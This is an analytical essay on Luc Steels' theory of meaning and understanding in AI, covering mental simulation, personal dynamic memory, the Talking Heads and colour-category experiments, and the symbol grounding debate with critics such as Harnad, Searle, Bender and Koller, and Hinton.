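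Steels could reasonably cite these results, since a system that produces a plausible series of steps without keeping track of the kitchen should make these mistakes. But when Lu and colleagues had the models work out the state of the kitchen before each action, hidden errors fell by up to 72%. A simpler method, in which the model revised its plan once using a checklist, raised Claude Opus 4.6's share of error-free plans from 11% to 44%.

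So mental simulation helps, as Steels thinks it should. But he did not expect that a language model could do much of the simulation itself, in words, when prompted.

### Can anyone collect the necessary knowledge?

An old objection to systems built on frames is that nobody can write down everything a cook knows about lids, eggshells and dirty chopping boards. Steels accepts that nobody can state complete axioms for an open domain, so he needs another way to supply the knowledge.

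In 2020 Steels answered the part of the objection about scale. Existing software could store up to 100 billion simple facts and draw inferences from them fast enough for interactive use, and he considered the problem of computational complexity solved. Steels and colleagues add that volunteers have built large encyclopaedic resources, that linguists have compiled inventories of frames, and that a system could learn more frames from examples.

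The reply about scale is incomplete. A database may have room for 100 billion facts and still lack the ones a cook needs, and encyclopaedias rarely explain that eggshells don't belong in the dough. Learning is a better answer, because a system that keeps learning would not need complete knowledge at the start. But the cookie system tested learning less than any other part of the answer, since its designers supplied all the frames.

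Language models may help Steels answer the old objection that symbolic methods cannot collect enough knowledge. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract actions and objects from online recipes and to draft formal definitions of them, which people then corrected. The cookie system's designers did much the same work by hand. If this approach succeeds on a larger scale, the objection will be much weaker, but only because statistical training supplied the missing knowledge.

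### Personal Dynamic Memory, planned and built

The discourse memory in the cookie system keeps track of one recipe. Personal Dynamic Memory was supposed to do something similar for an agent's whole past. A cook who has often baked cookies starts a new recipe with expectations about what will happen. Steels wanted stored narratives to guide interpretation in the same way, so the system would have fewer readings of each sentence to consider. A frame that fits the current situation could also prime the frame for whatever usually happens next.

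Steels called the organisation of this memory "the most critical bottleneck". The system has to find the relevant experience quickly among millions of others, so a plain list of facts would not be enough. It also can't store everything, because the full stream of sensor data, simulations and interpretations would use a great deal of energy and make retrieval harder. It therefore needs some way to decide what to store, which old experiences to bring back for a new one, and what to forget. Steels described these problems but did not solve them.

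The project initially planned a memory that would hold more than 10 to 100 billion facts and have a powerful mechanism for managing them, according to CORDIS's *Human-centric AI that will understand us better*, a description on the EU's research portal. The final report, CORDIS's *Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI*, describes a memory with two components. One contains common-sense and encyclopaedic knowledge, and the other is a model of the current situation, which the mental simulation consults and updates.

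Both are useful, but neither stores past narratives. The situation model resembles what psychologists call working memory. The cookie system's memory, too, mainly tracks the state of the kitchen and the things the next instruction might refer to.

The final report does mention one case of learning from experience. When the system returns to a recipe, it can use the timings from its earlier simulation to reorder the tasks and avoid waiting. Experience then changes later behaviour, as Steels wanted, but only for a recipe the system has already seen. Understanding his restaurant poster requires much more, because the viewer has to apply memories of many different restaurants and families to a new scene.

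### Narrative and memory in language models

Language models may have learned to build narratives to some extent, though they were not designed to. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, published in October 2026, tests this on three fairly small models: GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers scored more than 13,000 short texts for how prominent the characters are, how clearly events follow one another, and how vividly the text evokes a world. They then looked for parts of each network that were more active on texts with higher scores.

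This correlation might be a coincidence, so the researchers switched off the most informative parts, which were *features*, patterns of activity that a second network extracts from the first. Without these features, all three models became worse at predicting text, especially more narrative text. Switching off the same number of random features did not produce this difference.

The models' own stories changed too. On a five-point scale, the score for characters fell by 1.86 in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 for random features. When the researchers switched off only the features most closely associated with characters and asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, it gave advice on how to repair one.

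The features seem to help the models work out what happens next in a story, as well as produce text that sounds like one. In a test where a model has to choose the sensible ending for a four-sentence story, switching off the features reduced accuracy in English by 9.1 percentage points in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama, beyond the effect of switching off random features. Accuracy on elementary science questions showed no comparable loss. Without this test, the evidence above might only show that the models can distinguish stories from manuals.

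The evidence does not yet show narratives in Steels' sense. Many of the features respond to punctuation, and switching off the character features disturbed the order of events more than switching off the event features did. The study also finds no explicit network linking a character's motives to the consequences of their actions. But the models are tiny by 2026 standards, so their limits may not apply to language models in general.

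Constructing a narrative while reading usually leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model needs a separate way to remember it. Developers commonly add an external store, where the agent writes notes about what it has done. When a new task begins, a search procedure adds the relevant notes to the model's input. Steels' android for the 2025 Biennale also kept its memories in ordinary language.

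Such a store can meet several of Steels' requirements. It can hold interpretations instead of raw recordings, it grows out of the agent's own history, and old notes can affect how the agent interprets a new situation. If the agent rewrites its notes, new experiences can also change old notes. But somebody still has to decide what the agent records, retrieves and deletes. Steels left these problems open in 2020, and an external store doesn't solve them, though it gives engineers a place to work on them.

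Retrieval is probably the hardest of the three. A search for similar wording will find last week's salad when the agent makes another salad. The memory Steels describes would also have to recall a salad ruined by an unwashed cutting board when the agent is about to stir a nut-free sauce with the spoon from the peanut sauce. Accurately reporting an old conversation shows only that an agent can look something up, so a test for a Personal Dynamic Memory would have to check whether remembering the ruined salad leads the agent to wash the spoon.

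## Does meaning need contact with the world, and what do other critics say?

An agent has to build its narratives from categories. Steels thinks that people acquire categories by acting and communicating, not by sorting examples, so he doubts that a system trained on data alone can acquire human categories. This view goes back to his experiments in the 1990s, in which robots invented their own words.

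### Could a machine learn who is an adult?

The legal category "adult" is one of Steels' best examples. The age threshold depends on the country, and in Belgium marriage or parenthood can lower it. In his chapter of *Foundations for Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI*, Steels adds that it depends on the purpose, since some places let people drive before they come of age. He concludes that nobody can learn such a distinction from observation alone.

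Whether he is right depends on what the observations are. Suppose a developer trains a network on photographs labelled "adult" and "minor". The network might learn to estimate ages, but it could not classify a 17-year-old from the photograph alone, because a 17-year-old is an adult in Scotland and usually a minor in Belgium.

Now suppose the data are court records listing each person's age, country, marital status and children. An ordinary statistical method could probably recover the rule from enough records, but only because somebody who knew the law had chosen what to record. If the law changed, the method would keep applying the old rule until new cases accumulated.

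A language model, by contrast, is trained on text that includes the laws, commentaries on them, and stories about people who married young, so it doesn't have to infer the marriage age from cases when the text states it. If a parliament changes the age, a user can put the new rule in the prompt, and the strongest models' perfect scores on logic problems with explicit rules suggest that they could apply it. Steels' claim therefore holds for labelled examples but not for text, at least for the boundary of the category, because language transmits such distinctions, as he himself remarks.

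The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had already made a related point against Steels in *Language and the game of life* (2005). He argued that language evolved because it let people acquire categories through instruction instead of trial and error. "Adult" is one such category.

Steels could reply that a model may know the definition without understanding why it matters, since no law binds the model and it will never come of age. But a historian can understand who counted as a citizen in ancient Athens, although Athenian law doesn't affect her. It seems to be enough that she knows how the category mattered to the Athenians. Steels might answer that she can draw on her own experience of belonging to a community. That is a better reply, but he would be conceding that she learned the category from text. The dispute would then be about the more basic words she needed to understand the text.

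### What it takes to ground a word

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad compares a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters. The symbols may mean something to us, but Harnad asks how they could mean something to the system itself.

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next*, Steels (2008) gives a more technical account. He distinguishes the word "ball", the round object a child is playing with, and the concept that links them. The word is grounded if the agent has an effective method for deciding whether the concept applies to an object, such as a classifier that works on camera images.

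By this definition, some robots were using grounded words by the early 1970s. One called Shakey could carry out an instruction to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner, but its programmers had defined "big" and "pyramid" for it. Later robots learned such concepts from examples, though people chose the examples and supplied the words. Steels thinks the meanings came from people in both cases. He wants agents to develop their own distinctions, connect them to the world, and agree on words for them without human help.

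This standard is demanding. A language model fails it because people supplied all its words, but a child who learns English from her parents comes close to failing it too. Steels thinks this kind of learning is an important step but can't be the only one. He adds that speakers keep adjusting their language to each other. If you ask for the wine and I pass you the vinegar, we both learn that the bottles look alike. Even so, his standard seems better suited to explaining how a language could begin than to deciding whether a particular speaker understands it.

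### The Talking Heads

Steels tried to meet this standard in a public experiment that began in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris in 1999, which he describes in *The Talking Heads experiment* (2015). Pairs of cameras faced whiteboards with coloured geometric shapes. The agents were programs that travelled between the sites over the internet and took turns using the cameras. They played a *language game*, a routine exchange with a shared goal, in which one agent had to guess what the other was talking about:

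1. The speaker chooses a shape and looks for a category that distinguishes it from the others in view, such as being on the left.
2. It utters its best word for that category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables.
3. The hearer looks up the word and points to the shape that it takes the speaker to mean.
4. If the guess is right, both agents raise the score of the word they used and lower the scores of its competitors. If it is wrong, they lower the word's score, and the speaker points out the right shape so that the hearer can work out another meaning.

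The agents started without words or concepts, but Steels' team gave them sensory channels for properties such as position, size and colour. An agent formed categories by dividing a channel into smaller and smaller regions, and it discarded categories that did not help in the games.

Over four months, the agents played 400,000 games and grew in number to just under 2,000. They produced 8,000 words and 500 concepts, although eight words accounted for about 80% of use. Members of the public could teach words to agents, but "wogglesplat" still became more common than "gauche" and "links" as the word for "left". In roughly the first 200,000 games, the hearer's rate of correct guesses was usually between 70% and 80%.

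A shared vocabulary did emerge, and nobody had decided in advance what "wogglesplat" should mean. But the agents had more human help than Steels' standard allows. On the second day he found them failing badly, partly because they mistook reflected light for objects and partly because the scenes were too complicated. He simplified the scenes so that the agents could learn basic concepts first, and his team fixed a serious bug in the feedback. Choosing easy scenes for a learner is close to what he objects to in robots that learn from selected examples. He also regrets that keeping the installation running left too little time to collect and analyse data.

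### What language does to colour categories

*Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) gives better data on how language affects categories. The data come from computer simulations, not robots. The agents, usually ten to a population, received measurements of light reflected from 1,269 standard colour chips. In each game, an agent saw four chips and had to find a colour category that fitted only one of them.

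In some populations, the agents only learned to tell the chips apart. In others, they also played the guessing game and adjusted their categories according to whether they had understood each other. In a third kind, the agents inherited their categories, and those that distinguished colours best had offspring. Steels and Belpaeme ran five populations of each kind and measured how much the agents' categories differed, with zero meaning identical.

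| How agents got their categories | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without language | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Learning with language | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 to 6.1 |
| Inheritance, without language | 0.1 to 0.4 | 3.7 to 6.3 |

Agents that learned without language became almost perfect at telling colour chips apart, but each developed its own categories. Those that talked to each other developed very similar categories and communicated successfully in about 90% of games. Inheritance also produced shared categories without language, but much more slowly. When the researchers added new colours, learners adapted within a few dozen games, while inheritance took about 20 generations.

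Some colours are much more common than others in real scenes, which could lead everyone to the same categories. Steels and Belpaeme tested this with pixels from photographs of nature and of cities. The agents' categories became more alike, though still far from identical. They hardly became more similar to human colour categories, with a correlation of 0.62 for nature and 0.58 for cities, compared with 0.56 for random colours.

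This is probably the best evidence for Steels' view that examples are not enough, but it doesn't fully support his later statement that people's perceptual categories can't be derived from examples alone. He and Belpaeme expressly left open the possibility that learning from more varied environments, with more realistic constraints from the body, might produce the human categories.

The study also partly supports the other side. If talking aligns categories, then a system that learns from a huge amount of human language has access to what Steels says examples lack. But it doesn't get from reading the correction at the end of a failed game, when the speaker points to the right chip.

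In a 2005 reply to this study, Harnad objected that colours are not typical categories and that people use language for much more than naming things in view. His objection is strong for "adult", because pointing at people could not convey the rule about marriage.

### Had Steels already solved the problem?

In 2008 Steels declared the symbol grounding problem solved, based on such experiments. In the abstract of a 2012 talk, *Tackling the symbol grounding problem*, he said that only some aspects of it were solved. He sounded more cautious still in 2020, when he wrote that cheaper robots and deep learning for vision and movement did not in themselves solve the problem, but "they have made it possible to start addressing it seriously".

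The statements are compatible if we go by his explanations and ignore the title of the 2008 chapter. By "solved" he meant that researchers understood enough to build groups of agents that develop their own grounded symbols. In 2020 he was discussing something much larger, a memory that connects all of an agent's experience to its senses and movements. Researchers could understand how a mechanism works in a small world of coloured shapes and still be only beginning to make it work in a kitchen.

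The 2008 chapter also covers less than its title suggests. Steels sets aside abstract words such as "serendipity" and cultural ones such as "holy water", because no perceptual process will ever ground them. The legal sense of "adult", which he later used as an example against statistical learning, is cultural in the same way as "holy water", so the solution he announced never applied to it.

In 2020 Steels added that an agent should ground its symbols in what is relevant to it, which he distinguished from succeeding at a prediction task. The distinction is less clear than it seems, because his robots adjust their words after a failed language game only because somebody programmed them to, just as developers program a network to adjust after a wrong prediction. Unlike prediction, success in the games depends on an object both agents can see. That supports the case for a shared environment,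 but it doesn't show that anything matters to the robots.

### What other critics think is missing

The philosopher John Searle rejects more than Steels does. In his 1980 Chinese room argument, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concludes that manipulating symbols can never be enough for understanding, however good the answers are. He thinks the capacity of mental states to be about things is biological and may depend on biochemistry as much as lactation does.

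Steels replies that a system's organisation matters, not what it is made of. Money went on working when the euro replaced the franc and the lira, even though the coins and notes changed. He grants Searle only that the meanings in early robots came from their programmers. The language games would not persuade Searle, who held that signals from a robot's camera would just be more symbols for the person in the room. Steels' reply also means that he can't dismiss language models for lacking a biological brain. He has to show that their organisation is of the wrong kind.

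Harnad agrees with Steels that a machine could ground its symbols, and thinks it would need senses and a body to do so. In a 2025 paper, he still denied that ChatGPT understands, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, but he admitted that nobody really knows how it performs so well without that grounding. He and Steels disagree about whether perceptual categories come before language. According to Steels and Belpaeme, Harnad thinks people acquire the categories first and independently of language, but in their own simulations, agents that did so could not communicate well afterwards.

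The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whom Steels cites, define meaning as the relation between the form of an utterance and what the speaker wants to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people stranded there. It has never seen the things they write about, so it can't help when one of them asks how to fight off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

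*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) describes how Merrill and colleagues formalized Bender and Koller's argument. In the formal version, a learner can emulate meaning from the assertions in a text if, roughly, each expression in the language means the same in every context. Human languages don't meet this condition. But a limit on what a learner can achieve in every possible language doesn't tell us how well it will do in English. Today's language models can give sensible advice about the bear, so the example no longer works as a prediction, though Bender and Koller can still say that the advice means nothing to the model.

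Two other critics are closer to Steels in their concern with rich models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he also cites, thinks that AI lacks concepts like ours, which we can stretch by analogy to cover different situations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants AI to have explicit symbolic models of the world that it can update and reason over. Steels shares much of this, but he criticises symbolic AI for using symbols that have no systematic connection to the world. A model of a kitchen whose symbols were defined by a programmer would therefore be more likely to satisfy Marcus than Steels. By the same reasoning, Steels should be uneasy about his own group's almond-cookie system, whose designers wrote every frame by hand.

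None of these critics makes narrative and personal memory as central as Steels does. This makes his account of understanding richer than theirs, but also easier to satisfy in part. A language model with a store of notes may partly meet his requirement for personal memory, whereas Searle would not accept anything it wrote as evidence of understanding.

### The case that text is enough

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, says that language models do understand. He argues that a network can't reliably predict the next word of a good answer unless it has understood the question. In his view, understanding means turning words into features that interact in the right way, and it works much the same in people. Steels calls these numerical representations an indirect substitute for meaning, while Hinton thinks they are meaning itself.

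Philosophers have developed this position in more detail. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another. A model trained on text could then capture important aspects of meaning, because text reveals many of these relations.

Steels himself held a fairly similar view in 2008. He counted relations between concepts, and even the statistics of which words occur together, as part of the network through which people use language. He called the opposition between grounded and ungrounded processing "a bit of a red herring". In one of his examples, a guest asks for "the Bordeaux". Few people could tell whether a bottle contains Bordeaux without reading the label, so they depend on text even at the dinner table.

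Relations between words may not determine which things in the world the words refer to. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*, because language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. They think a model can solve it without a body if its internal states carry information about things in the world and training selected those states for doing so. The information can reach the model through people, who see a city and write about it. Training on human feedback helps because raters can reward an answer for being true, not just for being likely.

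Such feedback from raters resembles the correction at the end of a language game, which a model doesn't get from reading alone. It is less reliable, though, because a rater may approve a false answer that reads well, while a robot that points to the wrong shape has clearly failed.

Reto Gubelmann reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to pragmatic norms, the rules that govern how people use words in practice. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) summarises his view as being that language models can refer to the world without senses or a body. His argument should trouble Steels more than Hinton's does, because Steels also follows Wittgenstein in tying meaning to convention and use. The meaning of "adult", for example, consists largely of rules about who may vote, marry or sign a contract. If a model applies those rules correctly and responds properly to objections,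 it is hard to say what contact with the world would add.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) disputes this conclusion. It distinguishes grounding through the senses, through reliable information about the world, and through taking part in a community whose members give each other reasons. On this view, language models get around the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded, but they add nothing to that grounding and can lose some of it by hallucinating.

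The first part is plausible, but the second goes too far for current systems. A model that reads a thermometer and reports that the freezer has failed has a connection to the freezer that no human author gave it. It may not care about the food, but its statement is about that freezer and can be false.

### Do images or a body make a difference?

Some recent work suggests that networks can learn to connect words with their surroundings without being trained to. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces how this happens inside the models. In the middle layers, attention modules gather information about the environment and use it to predict words. The same mechanism appeared in dialogue that combines language with other kinds of input. It was present in two modern types of network but not in an older type, the unidirectional LSTM,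 so training on prediction doesn't produce it in every network.

These results count against the idea that a network trained on prediction can only link words to other words. They don't establish that images give a model a better grasp of meaning, since the mechanism also appeared in models that receive no images. A critic like Harnad could also say that the network connects words to its input and somebody still has to connect the input to the world, though if a model has a live camera, the camera makes that connection.

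*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that grounding does not require images. It proposes that models trained on different kinds of data share the same semantic structure. It also suggests, without fully working out the idea, that patterns of co-occurrence can ground a model's words if the world has caused those patterns in the right way. If this is right, a camera would give a model more information about the world but not a different kind of meaning.

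*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* takes a middle position, arguing that intelligence needs grounding, whether from text or from external labels, but not a body. Steels, by contrast, says that grounding clearly requires a body with sensors and the means to act. At the workshop behind his 2008 chapter, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro asked what the body contributes, since people could play the colour game sitting around a table. Steels answered that they would still need to see and point, and that having a body puts each speaker in a different place, which is why languages distinguish "my left" from "your left".

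His answer suggests a fairer test than the word "adult" or the names of colours. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one only on text and images and the other also on moving a robot among people, then have both follow instructions from someone facing them. If Steels is right about the body, the second model should more often identify correctly whose left the speaker means, including in rooms that were not in either model's training data.
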